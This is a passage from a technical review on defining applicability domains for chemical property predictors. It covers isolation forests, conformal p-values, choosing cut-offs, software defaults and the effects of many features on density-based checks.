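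They then measured how well each forest separated anomalies from normal points. For the three artificial data sets, they trained on 2,000 points and added 200 anomalies. The other four data sets are public benchmarks.

| Data | AUROC, standard forest | AUROC, extended forest |
|---|---|---|
| One round cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 |
| Noisy sine wave | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Cardio | 0.888 | 0.915 |
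| Ionosphere | 0.850 | 0.913 |
| Mammography | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Satellite | 0.714 | 0.778 |

The gains are smaller on the benchmark sets than on the artificial ones, which the researchers designed to expose the problem. They also report results for a fifth benchmark, ForestCover, but its four figures are identical to those for the sine wave, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

Hariri and colleagues found that the average score levels off far from the data with either kind of forest, so slanted cuts don't solve the problem of distant queries. Cuts can't be slanted when there is only one feature, so the extended forest gives the same results as the standard one on the six points.

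Slanted cuts also bring back the need for a common scale, because they add several features together and a feature with large numbers can dominate the sum. Cortes handles this by standardising the features at each cut, and cites a recommendation to combine only two or three at a time.

*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) makes cuts in some directions more likely than others, so that unusual values of chosen features lead to shorter paths. This could help where standardising falls short, because a chemist could give more weight to the features that matter for the property, but only if they know which those are.

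Another approach keeps the trees and changes the score. In *Isolation forests*, Cortes (2021) tested scores based on the density of points in the regions that the cuts create. With extended forests, the best score raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85 on one data set and from 0.61 to 0.70 on another, but lowered it slightly on a third. Density scores might also help with gaps. When a cut falls in the gap between 2 and 8, a query at 5 always lands on the wider side. A density score would be lower on that side, but path length does not account for this difference.

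### A test on solubility

In *Will we ever be able to accurately predict solubility?*, Llompart, Minoletti and colleagues (2024) used isolation forests to define the applicability domain of models that predict how well compounds dissolve in water. Their training set, AqSolDBc, was a cleaned version of a public collection and contained 8,047 compounds. Their test data came from OChem, an online database, and included 2,251 compounds not in AqSolDBc.

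The models needed a check like this. In cross-validation on AqSolDBc, a random forest (an ordinary predictor, not an isolation forest) had a root-mean-square error of 0.78 in the base-10 logarithm of solubility. On the 2,251 new compounds, the best models the researchers tried had errors of about 1.3 to 1.5, so their solubility predictions were typically off by a factor of 20 or more.

Llompart and colleagues trained isolation forests on AqSolDBc with the same 203 descriptors as the random forest. They varied the cut-off by raising the contamination, the share of training compounds to treat as outliers, from 0 to 0.99. At each value, they calculated the random forest's error on the OChem compounds that remained in-domain. The error generally fell as the domain shrank, and the pattern was similar for other predictors. At high contamination, the results became unstable because too few test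 compounds were left. At 0.99, the domain held only about 80 of the training compounds.

This suggests that the isolation forest's score carries some information about prediction error, but the error could have fallen for two other reasons. First, Llompart and colleagues applied the forests to "OChem's set", which has 7,463 compounds, 70% of which are also in AqSolDBc. If the test included these shared compounds, a stricter cut-off may have lowered the error partly by removing the compounds that the predictor had never seen. Second, laboratories disagreed more in their measurements of the compounds found only in OChem, and the researchers suspect that poor data explain part of the error on them. Rejecting those compounds would lower the measured error even if the predictions for them were no worse.

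The study also did not compare the isolation forest with any other way of defining the domain. With 203 descriptors and scikit-learn's default 100 trees, a query passes through at most 800 cuts, or about four per descriptor, so a single unusual value would hardly affect its score. In more recent tests by Yu and colleagues on materials networks, isolation forests had an average AUROC of 0.502, which is no better than guessing.

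## Choosing the cut-off

Every method so far gives each query a score, and the scores only rank queries from familiar to strange. To get a trusted region, the user has to pick a cut-off and reject everything beyond it. The user's choice also matters for the one-class SVM, which draws its own boundary, because the value chosen for nu largely decides where that boundary goes. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note that users often choose a cut-off by intuition or by looking at a plot, and then can't tell how often it will reject normal inputs.

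### Cut-offs from the training scores

The most lenient rule puts the cut-off at the lowest density of any training point, so the region contains the whole training set. It assumes that every training point belongs there, and a single stray compound or typing error makes that assumption false. For the six points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, with a Gaussian bandwidth of 1, the lowest training density is 0.116. Adding a seventh point at 30 lowers it to 0.057 and extends the region by about 0.7 on both sides of each group.

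Cervantes and colleagues applied four checks to their fungicide models: a minimum density, a range check and two measures of distance to the mean. They rejected a molecule only if it failed at least three. A molecule in an empty gap near the middle of the data passes the other three checks, so it is accepted even if it fails the density check. When they screened 1.2 million molecules, they rejected 421, or 0.03%. Each model had only about 600 training molecules, so I think the low rejection rate is due more to lenient checks than to models that apply to a wide range of molecules.

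A stricter rule rejects a fixed percentage of the training points, such as the 5% with the lowest density. A few stray points then have little effect, but the user has to guess how many stray points there are. Even if the training set is clean, the rule rejects 5% of it, which may be good data on rare kinds of compound.

Contamination sets this percentage in advance, while nu only caps it. Changing the contamination moves only the cut-off, but changing nu can also change how the queries rank. PyThresh, a Python toolkit, offers methods that find a cut-off from the scores, so the user doesn't have to guess the share of outliers. But a method that uses only the scores can't account for the consequences of a wrong prediction.

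### Training points count themselves

The density at a training point includes the bump centered on that point. A query has no bump of its own, so training points look more typical than queries that are just as close to the rest of the data. The effect is easy to remove from a kernel density estimate. The density at *x*ᵢ with that point left out is

*p̂*₋ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) = (*n* *p̂*(*x*ᵢ) − *K*(0)/*h*^*d*)/(*n* − 1)

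With a Gaussian bandwidth of 1, the estimated density at the training point 10 falls from 0.116 to 0.059 when that point is left out of the estimate. A cut-off of 0.116 ends the region at the outermost point of each group, so it rejects a query at 10.5. A cut-off of 0.059 extends the region about 0.85 past those points and accepts that query, but still rejects a query at 5, where the density is 0.0015.

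Narrow bandwidths make the bias much worse. With a bandwidth of 0.1, nearly all of the density at each training point comes from the kernel centred on it, so leaving the point out reduces the density there to almost zero. A cut-off set from the training densities would therefore accept the training data but reject almost every new query.

Gaussian mixtures have the same problem because their components are fitted to the training points. In the two-component mixture for the six points, leaving out the point at 0 and refitting cuts the density there from 0.12 to about 0.004.

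Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011), in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*, used simulated data with two features to measure how far the share of new points accepted fell from a 90% target. With 200 points, half of them used to choose the bandwidth, a cut-off at the matching percentile of the training densities accepted 88.2%. With 1,000 points it accepted 89.6%. They then lowered the cut-off by *K*(0)/(*nh*^*d*), the amount each training point adds to the density estimate at its own location. The regions then accepted 90.0% and 90.7% respectively, and their area grew by 6% to 8%. For a bandwidth fixed in advance, they proved that the lowered cut-off reaches the target on average, whatever the distribution.

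The bias was small in that test because many bumps overlapped at most points. Such overlap is less likely with a small training set or many features. Leave-one-out scores are safer, but not with the lowest-density rule. If the training set has a stray point at 30, its leave-one-out density is practically zero, and a cut-off at that density also accepts query 5. Setting the cut-off at a percentile of the leave-one-out scores avoids this when the training set is large enough.

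### Conformal p-values

For methods that are slow to refit, the user can instead hold some data back. The user fits the density estimate or classifier to one part of the data and scores the rest, called the calibration set. If higher scores are stranger, the conformal p-value of a query *x* is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration points that score at least as high as *x*)/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is now the number of calibration points. The user rejects the query if the p-value is at or below a chosen level.

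Suppose there are 99 calibration compounds and the level is 5%. If four of them score at least as high as the query, the p-value is 5/100 and the user rejects the query. If five do, the p-value is 6/100 and the user accepts the query. The cut-off is therefore the fifth-highest calibration score. A query from the same source as the calibration compounds is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and being rejected.

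Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that if a query comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, the chance that its p-value is at or below *t* is at most *t*. This guarantee holds for any score and any distribution, but it is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. The share of such queries that the user will reject at level *t* varies from one calibration set to another. If the scores have no ties, this share follows a Beta(*ℓ*, *n* + 1 − *ℓ*) distribution, where *n* is the number of calibration compounds and *ℓ* is (*n* + 1)*t*, rounded down. With 99 compounds and a level of 5%, the distribution is Beta(5, 95), and the share falls between about 2% and 9% for nine calibration sets in ten. With 999 compounds, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

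Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes rejection harder. With 1,000 calibration points, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

The guarantee limits how often the region rejects queries that resemble the calibration data, but not how often it accepts strange ones. A score drawn at random, with no reference to the molecule, would also satisfy the guarantee, and would accept 95% of strange queries. The formula doesn't use the measured property either, so it doesn't show how accurate the accepted predictions are.

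Tied densities can stop the rule from rejecting anything. Suppose 6 of the 99 calibration compounds have zero density under an Epanechnikov kernel. Every distant query also has zero density, so its p-value is 7/100 and the user accepts it at the 5% level. A Gaussian kernel avoids this, as long as the software works with log densities.

The size of the calibration set matters for a similar reason. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so with fewer than 19 calibration points the test cannot reject any compound at the 5% level. If the user cannot spare that many compounds, they can split the data into, say, ten parts and score each part with a detector fitted to the other nine. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach include this method in their Python package, nonconform, but warn that this method's guarantee is weaker than that of a single split.

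The split between training and calibration data also affects the cut-off. If a random split puts close relatives of the calibration compounds in the training set, those compounds score as too familiar, much as they do when a point counts toward its own density estimate. The cut-off is then too strict for a query from a new chemical family. Holding out whole families for calibration fixes this if users will mostly submit compounds from new families.

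### Screening many queries at once

At a level of 5%, a screen of 10,000 familiar molecules would reject about 500 of them. Bates and colleagues show that a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works with conformal p-values. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of familiar queries among those rejected. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *k*/*m* times the chosen rate, and rejects the *k* queries with the smallest p-values.

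In a demonstration on a public space shuttle data set, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach used an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration points and a target rate of 20%. The observed rate was 18%, and the forest caught 99% of the anomalies.

Results can be far worse when strange queries are rare. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider 1,000 calibration points, 1,000 queries and a target rate of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the procedure can reject queries with that value only if there are at least ten of them. A perfect detector therefore catches every strange query if the batch contains ten, but only 3% of them on average if it contains five. They also found that detectors with the same AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies caught, because the procedure catches only anomalies that outscore nearly all the calibration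 points.

The correction makes the trusted region awkward to use because whether a user accepts a molecule can depend on which other molecules are in the batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives simultaneous upper limits on the share of false rejections, which should help users compare several cut-offs before choosing one.

### Cut-offs tuned on prediction errors

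None of these rules uses the predictor's errors. A user with held-out data that include measured properties can label each prediction as good or bad and choose the cut-off that best separates the two, as Schultz and colleagues do. This assumes that the relation between score and error will be the same for future queries. The main risk is that the cut-off may be too generous for new kinds of query that are rare in the held-out data.

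In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used this approach to search for materials with a very high or low work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. Their density score runs from 0 to 1, and they set the cut-off at 0.97, where the typical error reached about half the standard deviation of the work function in the data. Schultz and colleagues had tolerated errors up to a full standard deviation, about the error you would get by always guessing the mean.

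In the data used to assess the cut-off, bad predictions that it accepted made up 0.64% of all points, and bad predictions that it rejected made up 9.4%. Good predictions that it rejected made up between 4% and 6% (the published percentages don't quite add up), so it rejected at least six good predictions for every bad one it accepted. In the actual search, it kept 10.5 million of about 11 million surfaces.

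The choice of what to optimise can greatly change the size of the region. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Applicability Domains of QSPR Models for Chemical Reactions*, Rakhimbekova, Madzhidov and colleagues (2020) tuned several methods on four sets of reactions. They called a prediction bad if its error was more than three times the model's root-mean-square error. When they tuned for the average of the share of bad predictions rejected and the share of good ones accepted, the one-class SVM combined with a check on reaction type had a coverage of only 29% to 68%, although the check alone had a coverage of at least 93%. When they tuned for the difference in error between rejected and accepted reactions, average coverage was 94% or more across the methods.

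Only 1% to 2% of the predictions were bad, so the first target gives one bad prediction the same weight as 50 to 100 good ones. Users who adopt it probably don't notice that they are accepting this weighting. Rakhimbekova and colleagues also tried tuning for the improvement in fit inside the domain, but stopped because this often produced either a tiny, accurate region or one that accepted nearly everything.

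The settings were chosen on one part of the data and the results were measured on another. This is essential because a cut-off tested on the predictions used to tune it will look better than it is.

### The costs of the two errors

It's better to choose the exchange rate deliberately. Let *W* be the cost of acting on a wrong prediction and *M* the cost of rejecting a good one, such as a missed discovery. If a query's prediction has a chance *q* of being wrong, accepting it costs *qW* on average and rejecting it costs (1 − *q*)*M*. The user should accept the query when

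*q* < *M*/(*M* + *W*)

Suppose a user ranks 100 queries from familiar to strange, in five groups of 20, and the predictor gets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 wrong in successive groups. The table shows the total penalty at each cut-off for two users. For the first, accepting a wrong prediction carries a penalty of 5 and rejecting a correct one carries a penalty of 1. For the second, the penalties are reversed.

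| Coverage | Wrong predictions accepted | Good predictions rejected | Cost, wrong predictions expensive | Cost, missed discoveries expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 51 | 56 | 256 |
| 40% | 3 | 33 | 48 | 168 |
| 60% | 7 | 17 | 52 | 92 |
| 80% | 15 | 5 | 80 | 40 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 150 | 30 |

The first user should accept 40 queries. The second should accept all 100, even though three quarters of the predictions in the last group are wrong. Someone using a toxicity prediction in place of an animal test is more like the first user, and someone choosing molecules for a cheap laboratory test is more like the second. A conformal level of 5% would match the best cut-off for either user only by coincidence.

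All of this depends on *q* rising with the score. If it doesn't, a stricter cut-off loses coverage and gains nothing.

In the work-function search, a wrong prediction mostly wasted computing time. Meng and colleagues ran about 1,500 quantum-mechanical calculations on their best candidates, and 436 surfaces met the target of below 2 or above 6 electronvolts. That is a good success rate, which suggests they could have tolerated more wrong predictions. Their cut-off also rejected every training surface above 7 electronvolts, the kind of material they were looking for. However, the predictor's average error was 1.87 electronvolts when they tested it on values more extreme than any in its training data, compared with 0.12 on new materials in general. A reasonable compromise would be to use a small share of the calculations to check rejected surfaces.

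### Default settings

Many users never choose a cut-off and get the software's default. In *Source code for pyod.models.kde*, Tamamori sets the default contamination, the assumed fraction of outliers, to 0.1 for the kernel density detector in PyOD, a Python library for finding outliers. The code calculates the cut-off from the scores of the training points, so each point's density estimate includes the point itself. The default bandwidth is 1.0 in whatever units the data have.

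scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* cuts at a score of 0.5 by default, which doesn't correspond to any fixed share of the training data. With the exact scores worked out earlier for the six points, it would reject 0, 2, 8 and 10, although 2 and 8 are close enough to the cut-off that small approximations in the software could save them. The package molprop, which predicts molecular properties, sets nu to 0.01 for its one-class SVMs, far below the 0.5 in scikit-learn. scikit-fingerprints' *skfp.applicability domain.KNNADChecker*, which uses distances to the nearest training molecules, puts the cut-off at the 95th percentile.

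The table shows what these defaults would mean for a training set of 2,000 compounds.

| Software | Method | Default | Training compounds outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyOD | Kernel density estimate | Contamination 0.1 | About 200 |
| scikit-learn | Isolation forest | Score of 0.5 | Depends on the data |
| scikit-learn | One-class SVM | Nu 0.5 | Up to 1,000 |
| molprop | One-class SVM | Nu 0.01 | Up to 20 |
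| scikit-fingerprints | Nearest-neighbour distance | 95th percentile | About 100 |

When a paper compares two methods at their default settings, it may mostly be comparing their cut-offs. Defaults also change between software versions. The default contamination for scikit-learn's isolation forest was 0.1 before version 0.22, so the same script can give different trusted regions on two computers with different versions installed. Anyone who publishes a trusted region should give the cut-off as a number and the rule that produced it.

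## What happens when there are many features

The worked examples so far have had one or two features, but scientific models usually have many more. Llompart and colleagues used 203 descriptors to predict solubility. Each added feature makes it harder to find where the training data are dense, which is called the curse of dimensionality. The term covers three effects: the data become sparser, typical points lie farther from the peak of the density, and the distances between points become more similar.

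### Most of the space is empty

When there are many features, even a wide neighbourhood around a query is likely to contain no training points, because it fills so little of the space. A ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions has volume π^(*d*/2) *r*^*d*/Γ(*d*/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A circle of radius 0.5 fills 79% of the unit square. In the ten-dimensional unit cube, a ball of the same radius still touches every face but fills only 0.25% of the volume. With 25 features the ball fills a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so nearly all the volume is in the corners.

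*The curse of dimensionality*, a set of course notes, gives a lower limit on the average distance from a query to the nearest of *n* training points, when all of them are spread evenly through the unit cube:

(*d*/(*d* + 1)) × Γ(*d*/2 + 1)^(1/*d*)/√π × *n*^(−1/*d*)

With 1,000 training points, this distance is 0.00025 for one feature, 0.41 for ten and 0.96 for 25. With a million points, the limit for 25 features would still be 0.73.

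Empty space is an especially serious problem for kernels that fall to zero at a finite distance. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) gives the example of a kernel that multiplies one Epanechnikov bump per feature, so that each training point covers a box with sides of twice the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.1, five bumps cover the interval from 0 to 1, but covering the ten-dimensional cube takes 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million. A training set of 1,000 points covers at most about 0.01% of the cube, so almost every query gets a density of zero, including queries from the same source as the training data.

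### How much data a density estimate needs

A wider bandwidth fills the gaps between data points but blurs the density estimate. With the best bandwidth, the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate shrinks as *n*^(−4/(4+*d*)) for *n* data points and *d* features, provided the density is reasonably smooth. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature, 11 times as much with ten and 150 times as much with 25.

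Using a different estimator would not help in general. Carnegie Mellon's *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, states a matching lower bound, which means that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all densities of that smoothness. Such bounds describe the worst case, but *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that for kernel density estimates the slow rate applies to almost any density.

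In his 1986 textbook on density estimation, Bernard Silverman calculated how many points a kernel estimate needs, for different numbers of features, to bring its mean squared error at the centre below 10% of the squared true density there. He assumed the best possible bandwidth and a standard Gaussian density, in which the features are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last row extends the calculation to 25 features.

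| Features | Training points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 25 | About 2 × 10¹⁷ |

This target is lenient because it allows a typical error of about 30% at the point where data are most plentiful, whereas the edge of a trusted region lies where data are sparse. *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation with simplified vine* (2015) quotes a similar comparison, in which matching the accuracy of 50 points with one feature takes over a million points with ten features.

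Simulations show the same problem. In *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021) used simulated samples of 100,000 points to estimate how the density of one quantity depends on others. When every feature was relevant, their method performed poorly beyond five dimensions. Few scientific training sets are that large, so the density values from a kernel density estimate with 25 features are probably wrong.

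### Typical points are far from the peak

With many features, the region where the density is highest can contain hardly any points, even if the density is known exactly. In a standard Gaussian with *d* features, the squared distance from the centre averages *d*, and the density at that distance is e^(−*d*/2) times the density at the centre. With 25 features, the density at the centre is e^12.5, or about 270,000, times the density at a typical point. Yet only about one point in 20,000 lies within a distance of 2.5 from the centre, half the typical distance, because that region has so little volume.

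This matters for scores that divide by the maximum density. Schultz and colleagues score a query as 1 minus the ratio of its density to the highest density at any training point. The table shows how such a score would behave for a perfectly known Gaussian if it divided by the density at the centre and accepted queries that score below 0.97.

| Features | Density at the centre, relative to a typical point | Legitimate queries accepted |
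|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 99% |
| 10 | 150 times | 28% |
| 25 | 270,000 times | 0.015% |

The cut-off of 0.97 defines a large region with one feature and an almost empty one with 25, so a cut-off copied from a paper with a different number of features is meaningless.

The effect is a little weaker if we use the densest training point instead of the centre. With 1,000 training points and 25 features, the training point closest to the centre is typically at a squared distance of about 9 from it, and the density there is about 3,000 times the density at a typical point.

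In a real kernel density estimate, the bias from counting each training point in its own density is a bigger problem. With 1,000 training points from the same 25-feature Gaussian and a Gaussian kernel with Scott's bandwidth (0.79), a typical training point's own kernel adds about 360,000 times as much to the density at that point as the expected total from the other 999. A new query therefore scores 1.00 to several decimal places however ordinary it is, so the user has to set the cut-off from held-out or leave-one-out scores.

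It also helps to work with log densities. At the usual precision, a computer rounds the score to exactly 1 once the density falls below about 10⁻¹⁶ of the maximum, so all queries beyond that point tie even though their log densities differ. The log densities of the legitimate points in the 25-feature Gaussian have a standard deviation of only 3.5, so a percentile of held-out scores on this scale gives a usable cut-off.

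### Distances become alike

With many features, any two points tend to be about as far apart as any other two, an effect that Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call distance concentration. This happens because the squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, and variations in independent terms largely cancel. For points drawn at random from a standard Gaussian, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is 76% of the mean distance with one feature, 14% with 25 and 2% with 1,000. With 1,000 features and 1,000 training points, the farthest training point from a typical query is only about 13% farther away than the nearest.

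*When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, by Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, gives the classic result for a fixed number of training points and a growing number of features. If the variance of the distance from the query to a random training point, divided by the square of the average distance, tends to zero as the number of features grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. The features do not have to be independent or follow the same distribution. In the paper's experiments on real and synthetic data, the effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 features. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) calls a query unstable when all the points are nearly the same distance from it, because there is then little reason to prefer one neighbour to another.

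Real data often don't meet the condition under which distances become nearly equal, so distances can still help define a trusted region. Suppose the data form two Gaussian clusters whose means differ by two standard deviations in every feature. Points in different clusters are then about 1.7 times as far apart as points in the same cluster, whether there are 25 features or 1,000. But the clusters have to differ in a fair share of the features. If they differ by that much in only five out of 1,000, the ratio is about 1.005.

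Distances also keep their relative spread when the features depend on only a few underlying quantities. If a chemist describes molecules by 1,000 descriptors that all depend on three quantities, such as size, polarity and flexibility, the points lie on a three-dimensional surface, and the relative spread of their distances is what it would be with about three features. The simplest case is one feature copied 1,000 times, which multiplies every distance by the same number and so leaves the relative spread unchanged.

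Density estimates can also benefit from low intrinsic dimension. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume* (2018) shows that how fast a kernel density estimate converges depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower than the number of features. But according to Carnegie Mellon, least-squares cross-validation favours a bandwidth of zero if the points lie exactly on a curve or surface. This can easily happen with chemical descriptors, for instance when one is the sum of two others.

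### One strange value among many

Suppose a query is ordinary in every feature except one, where it is five standard deviations from the mean. The features are independent and Gaussian, the density is known exactly, and the cut-off rejects 5% of legitimate queries.

| Features | Chance of rejecting the strange query |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 97% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 13% |

The strange value adds about 24 to the squared distance from the centre. Ordinary variation in that squared distance has a standard deviation of 7 with 25 features and 45 with 1,000. More training data would not make the value easier to detect, because these figures hold even when the density estimate is perfect.

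Extra features can help when queries differ from the training data in every feature. If queries from a new source differ by half a standard deviation in each one, distance from the centre gives an AUROC of about 0.71 with 25 features and over 0.99 with 1,000. Extra features do harm when they are unrelated to what makes a query unusual. Which features these are varies from one query to the next, so a chemist can't know them in advance.

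### How the four methods suffer

With one or two features, a kernel density estimate usually works well over a wide range of bandwidths. Adding features shrinks that range, because distances between points in the same cluster become closer to distances between points in different clusters. When the bandwidth is very large, a Gaussian kernel ranks query points only by their distance from the mean of the training data.

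The problem with Gaussian mixtures is the number of parameters. One full covariance matrix for 1,000 features has 500,500 distinct entries. Software adds a small constant to the variances, which prevents a crash, but the fitted density then depends on that constant in directions where the data do not vary.

One-class SVMs with a Gaussian kernel have the same problem because the kernel is computed from distances. With 25 standardised features and a kernel width of 1, two typical points have a similarity of about 10⁻¹¹, so the SVM rejects practically every new query. Scikit-learn's default widens the kernel as the number of features grows, which keeps the similarity of two typical points near 0.14. The similarities still bunch together as features are added. The range within one standard deviation is 0.08 to 0.24 with 25 features, but only 0.12 to 0.15 with 1,000.

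Distance concentration does not affect isolation forests directly, but they choose features at random, so a strange value in one feature changes the score less as the number of features grows. Suppose a query is strange in one feature and passes through eight cuts in each of 100 trees. With 25 features, about 28 of the trees test the strange one along the query's path. With 1,000 features, fewer than one tree does on average, and in 45% of forests none of the query's 800 cuts involves that feature. Growing 1,000 trees makes it very likely that some cut will test it, but the score is an average over all the trees, and so few of them test the feature that the score stays close to that of an ordinary query.

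### Good rankings from bad densities

Despite these problems, density methods can work with 25 features because defining a trusted region requires only ranking the queries by density and setting a cut-off on the same scale. If every density estimate is 1,000 times too low, a cut-off set from held-out scores is also 1,000 times too low, so no decision changes.

Errors in a density estimate can be large when there are many features. For example, blurring a standard Gaussian with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives a wider Gaussian, and with 25 features its value at the centre is too low by a factor of 2^12.5, or about 5,800. But both densities decrease with distance from the centre, so the blurred one still ranks every pair of queries correctly.

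When there are many features, Carnegie Mellon recommends settling for an estimate that finds the regions holding most of the probability, rather than a precise density. One suggestion is to keep the bandwidth *h* fixed and estimate the blurred density instead of the true one. With *n* training points, the error then shrinks as 1/√*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, for any number of features *d*. But the underlying bound depends on *n* times *h*^*d*. With a bandwidth of 0.5 and 25 features, *h*^*d* is 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound could require an enormous training set to be useful.

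The ranking can also be wrong. Blurring did not harm the single Gaussian's ranking, but in the six-point example it gave the empty gap a higher estimated density than the training data. Random error also changes the order, mainly among queries with similar densities. A query far from the training data in many features will usually still rank as strange, which may be why the Gaussian mixture in Tan and colleagues' ammonia test did well with 128 features and only 78 structures. Queries near the boundary, or strange in only a few features, are more likely to be misranked.

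### A test with up to 1,000 features

Schultz and colleagues measured the effect of the number of features directly. They used a random forest to predict the energy barrier for an impurity atom moving through a host metal, with data on 408 combinations of metal and impurity. They started with the 25 features they had selected for the predictor and repeated the whole analysis with 50, 75, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. They added features in order of importance up to 100 and at random after that. The features beyond the first 25 did not change the predictor's error much, so most of them were irrelevant or redundant.

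Under the single-error rule, the best F1 score was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with the larger sets. The researchers consider the drop modest, given that the largest set had up to 40 times as many features. But even a weak detector can get a high F1 score. In their main results with 25 features, the F1 score was 0.92, but accepting every query would have scored 0.73 because 57% of test predictions were in-domain. If the in-domain share stayed about the same, a drop of 0.09 removed nearly half of the density score's advantage over having no check.

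The detector still worked with 1,000 features and at most 408 training points, although by Silverman's standard even 25 features would need 2 × 10¹⁷ points. The bandwidth rule probably helped, because it uses distances between neighbours and so widens the bandwidth automatically as features are added. The test was also fairly easy, since many of the queries came from whole clusters held out of training. It covered only one data set and one predictor, and the researchers expect the loss to vary with both. They recommend selecting a modest number of features, and 50 or fewer worked best in this test.

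### Selecting features

Using fewer features reduces all three effects. The simplest way is to keep only the features that most influence the predictions. This removes noise from the distances and prevents false alarms caused by unusual values in features unrelated to the property.

Feature selection may discard the feature that makes a query unusual, because it measures how useful each feature is on the training data. If none of the training molecules contains fluorine, the number of fluorine atoms is always zero, so it can't help the predictor and any selection method will drop it. A query with six fluorine atoms may then pass the domain check, which no longer uses the fluorine count, even though the predictor has learned nothing about fluorine's effect.

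A separate check on the discarded features is a sensible precaution, but a plain range check on all of them rejects too many legitimate queries. With 1,000 training points, a legitimate query has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside the training range of any one feature. With 1,000 independent features, it has an 86% chance of falling outside at least one range. It is better to apply the strict check only to features that are constant or nearly constant in the training set, where any change is informative, and to allow a margin on the others.

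### Principal components

Principal component analysis replaces the features with new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals, chosen so that the first few capture as much of the variance as possible. It suits data with many overlapping features. Schultz and colleagues mention an earlier method that reduced the features to five principal components before drawing a convex hull.

Variance within the training set is a poor guide to which directions will reveal an unusual query. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99. The first principal component, along their sum, has 99.5% of the variance, and most users would drop the second, which measures their difference. A query with values 2 and −2 has no unusual value on either feature alone. It scores 0 on the first component, the most typical value possible, but is 28 standard deviations from the mean on the second. Dropping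 the second component would remove the only evidence that the query doesn't fit the training data, and that component detects the mismatch well because the training data varies so little along it.

Users can recover most of this evidence by also measuring how far a query lies from the plane of the retained components and rejecting it if that distance is unusually large. The query above is 2.8 from the plane, while training points are typically 0.1 from it. Users then have to choose a second cut-off, but omitting this check seems reckless. The likelihood rule for Gaspar's topographic maps needs no separate check because its Gaussians extend in every original direction, so a query far from the sheet gets a low likelihood.

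Principal component analysis also doesn't use the property being predicted. If 50 of a molecule's descriptors are different measures of its size, the first component will measure size, whether or not size helps predict the property.

### Learned features and simpler densities

A neural network trained to predict the property also produces a compact set of features in its later layers. Schultz and colleagues suggested building a density estimate on these features but had not tested the idea. The work on atomic forces described earlier had already done something similar with Gaussian mixtures. Learned features can capture curved patterns that principal components miss, and they reflect what the predictor uses.

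Features learned by a network can also lose important information, as with the other methods, but the loss is harder to inspect. Training does not require the network to preserve differences that don't help on the training data, so it can give a strange input nearly the same features as a familiar one. A chemist can look through a list of discarded descriptors and notice that fluorine is missing, but there is no such list for a hidden layer. The trusted region is also specific to one predictor. Retraining changes what the features mean, so the user has to fit the density and choose the cut-off again.

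Another option is to keep all the features and simplify the density instead. One method, described by Carnegie Mellon, treats the features as independent, so the joint density is a product of one-dimensional estimates that need little data. This again misses some strange queries. With the two correlated features, for example, the density is the same at (2, −2) as at (2, 2). A less drastic simplification links pairs of features without forming any loops, and needs only one- and two-dimensional estimates. It would catch (2, −2) if it linked those two features, but it can still miss a query that is strange only in its combination of three features.

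## Does low density mean a worse prediction?

A density cut-off reduces errors only if predictions get worse as density falls. The usual argument that they do has three steps:

1. A model learns better where it has more training data.
2. A density estimate shows where the training data are.
3. Predictions at low density are therefore less reliable.

Schultz and colleagues use this argument to justify their simple method, writing that "ML models learn best where there is more training data". Baskin, Kireeva and Varnek went further in their 2010 work with one-class SVMs, writing that one could prove that a model predicts better for test compounds in the high-density region than for those outside it. Whether this is true depends on the predictor and the property, as a very simple predictor shows.

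### What a proof has to assume

Suppose a predictor averages the measured values of all training points within a distance *h* of the query. With one feature and *n* training points, a query at *x* has about 2*hnp*(*x*) such neighbours, where *p* is the density. If each measurement has random noise with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error against a new measurement is roughly

*b*(*x*)² + *σ*²/(2*hnp*(*x*)) + *σ*²

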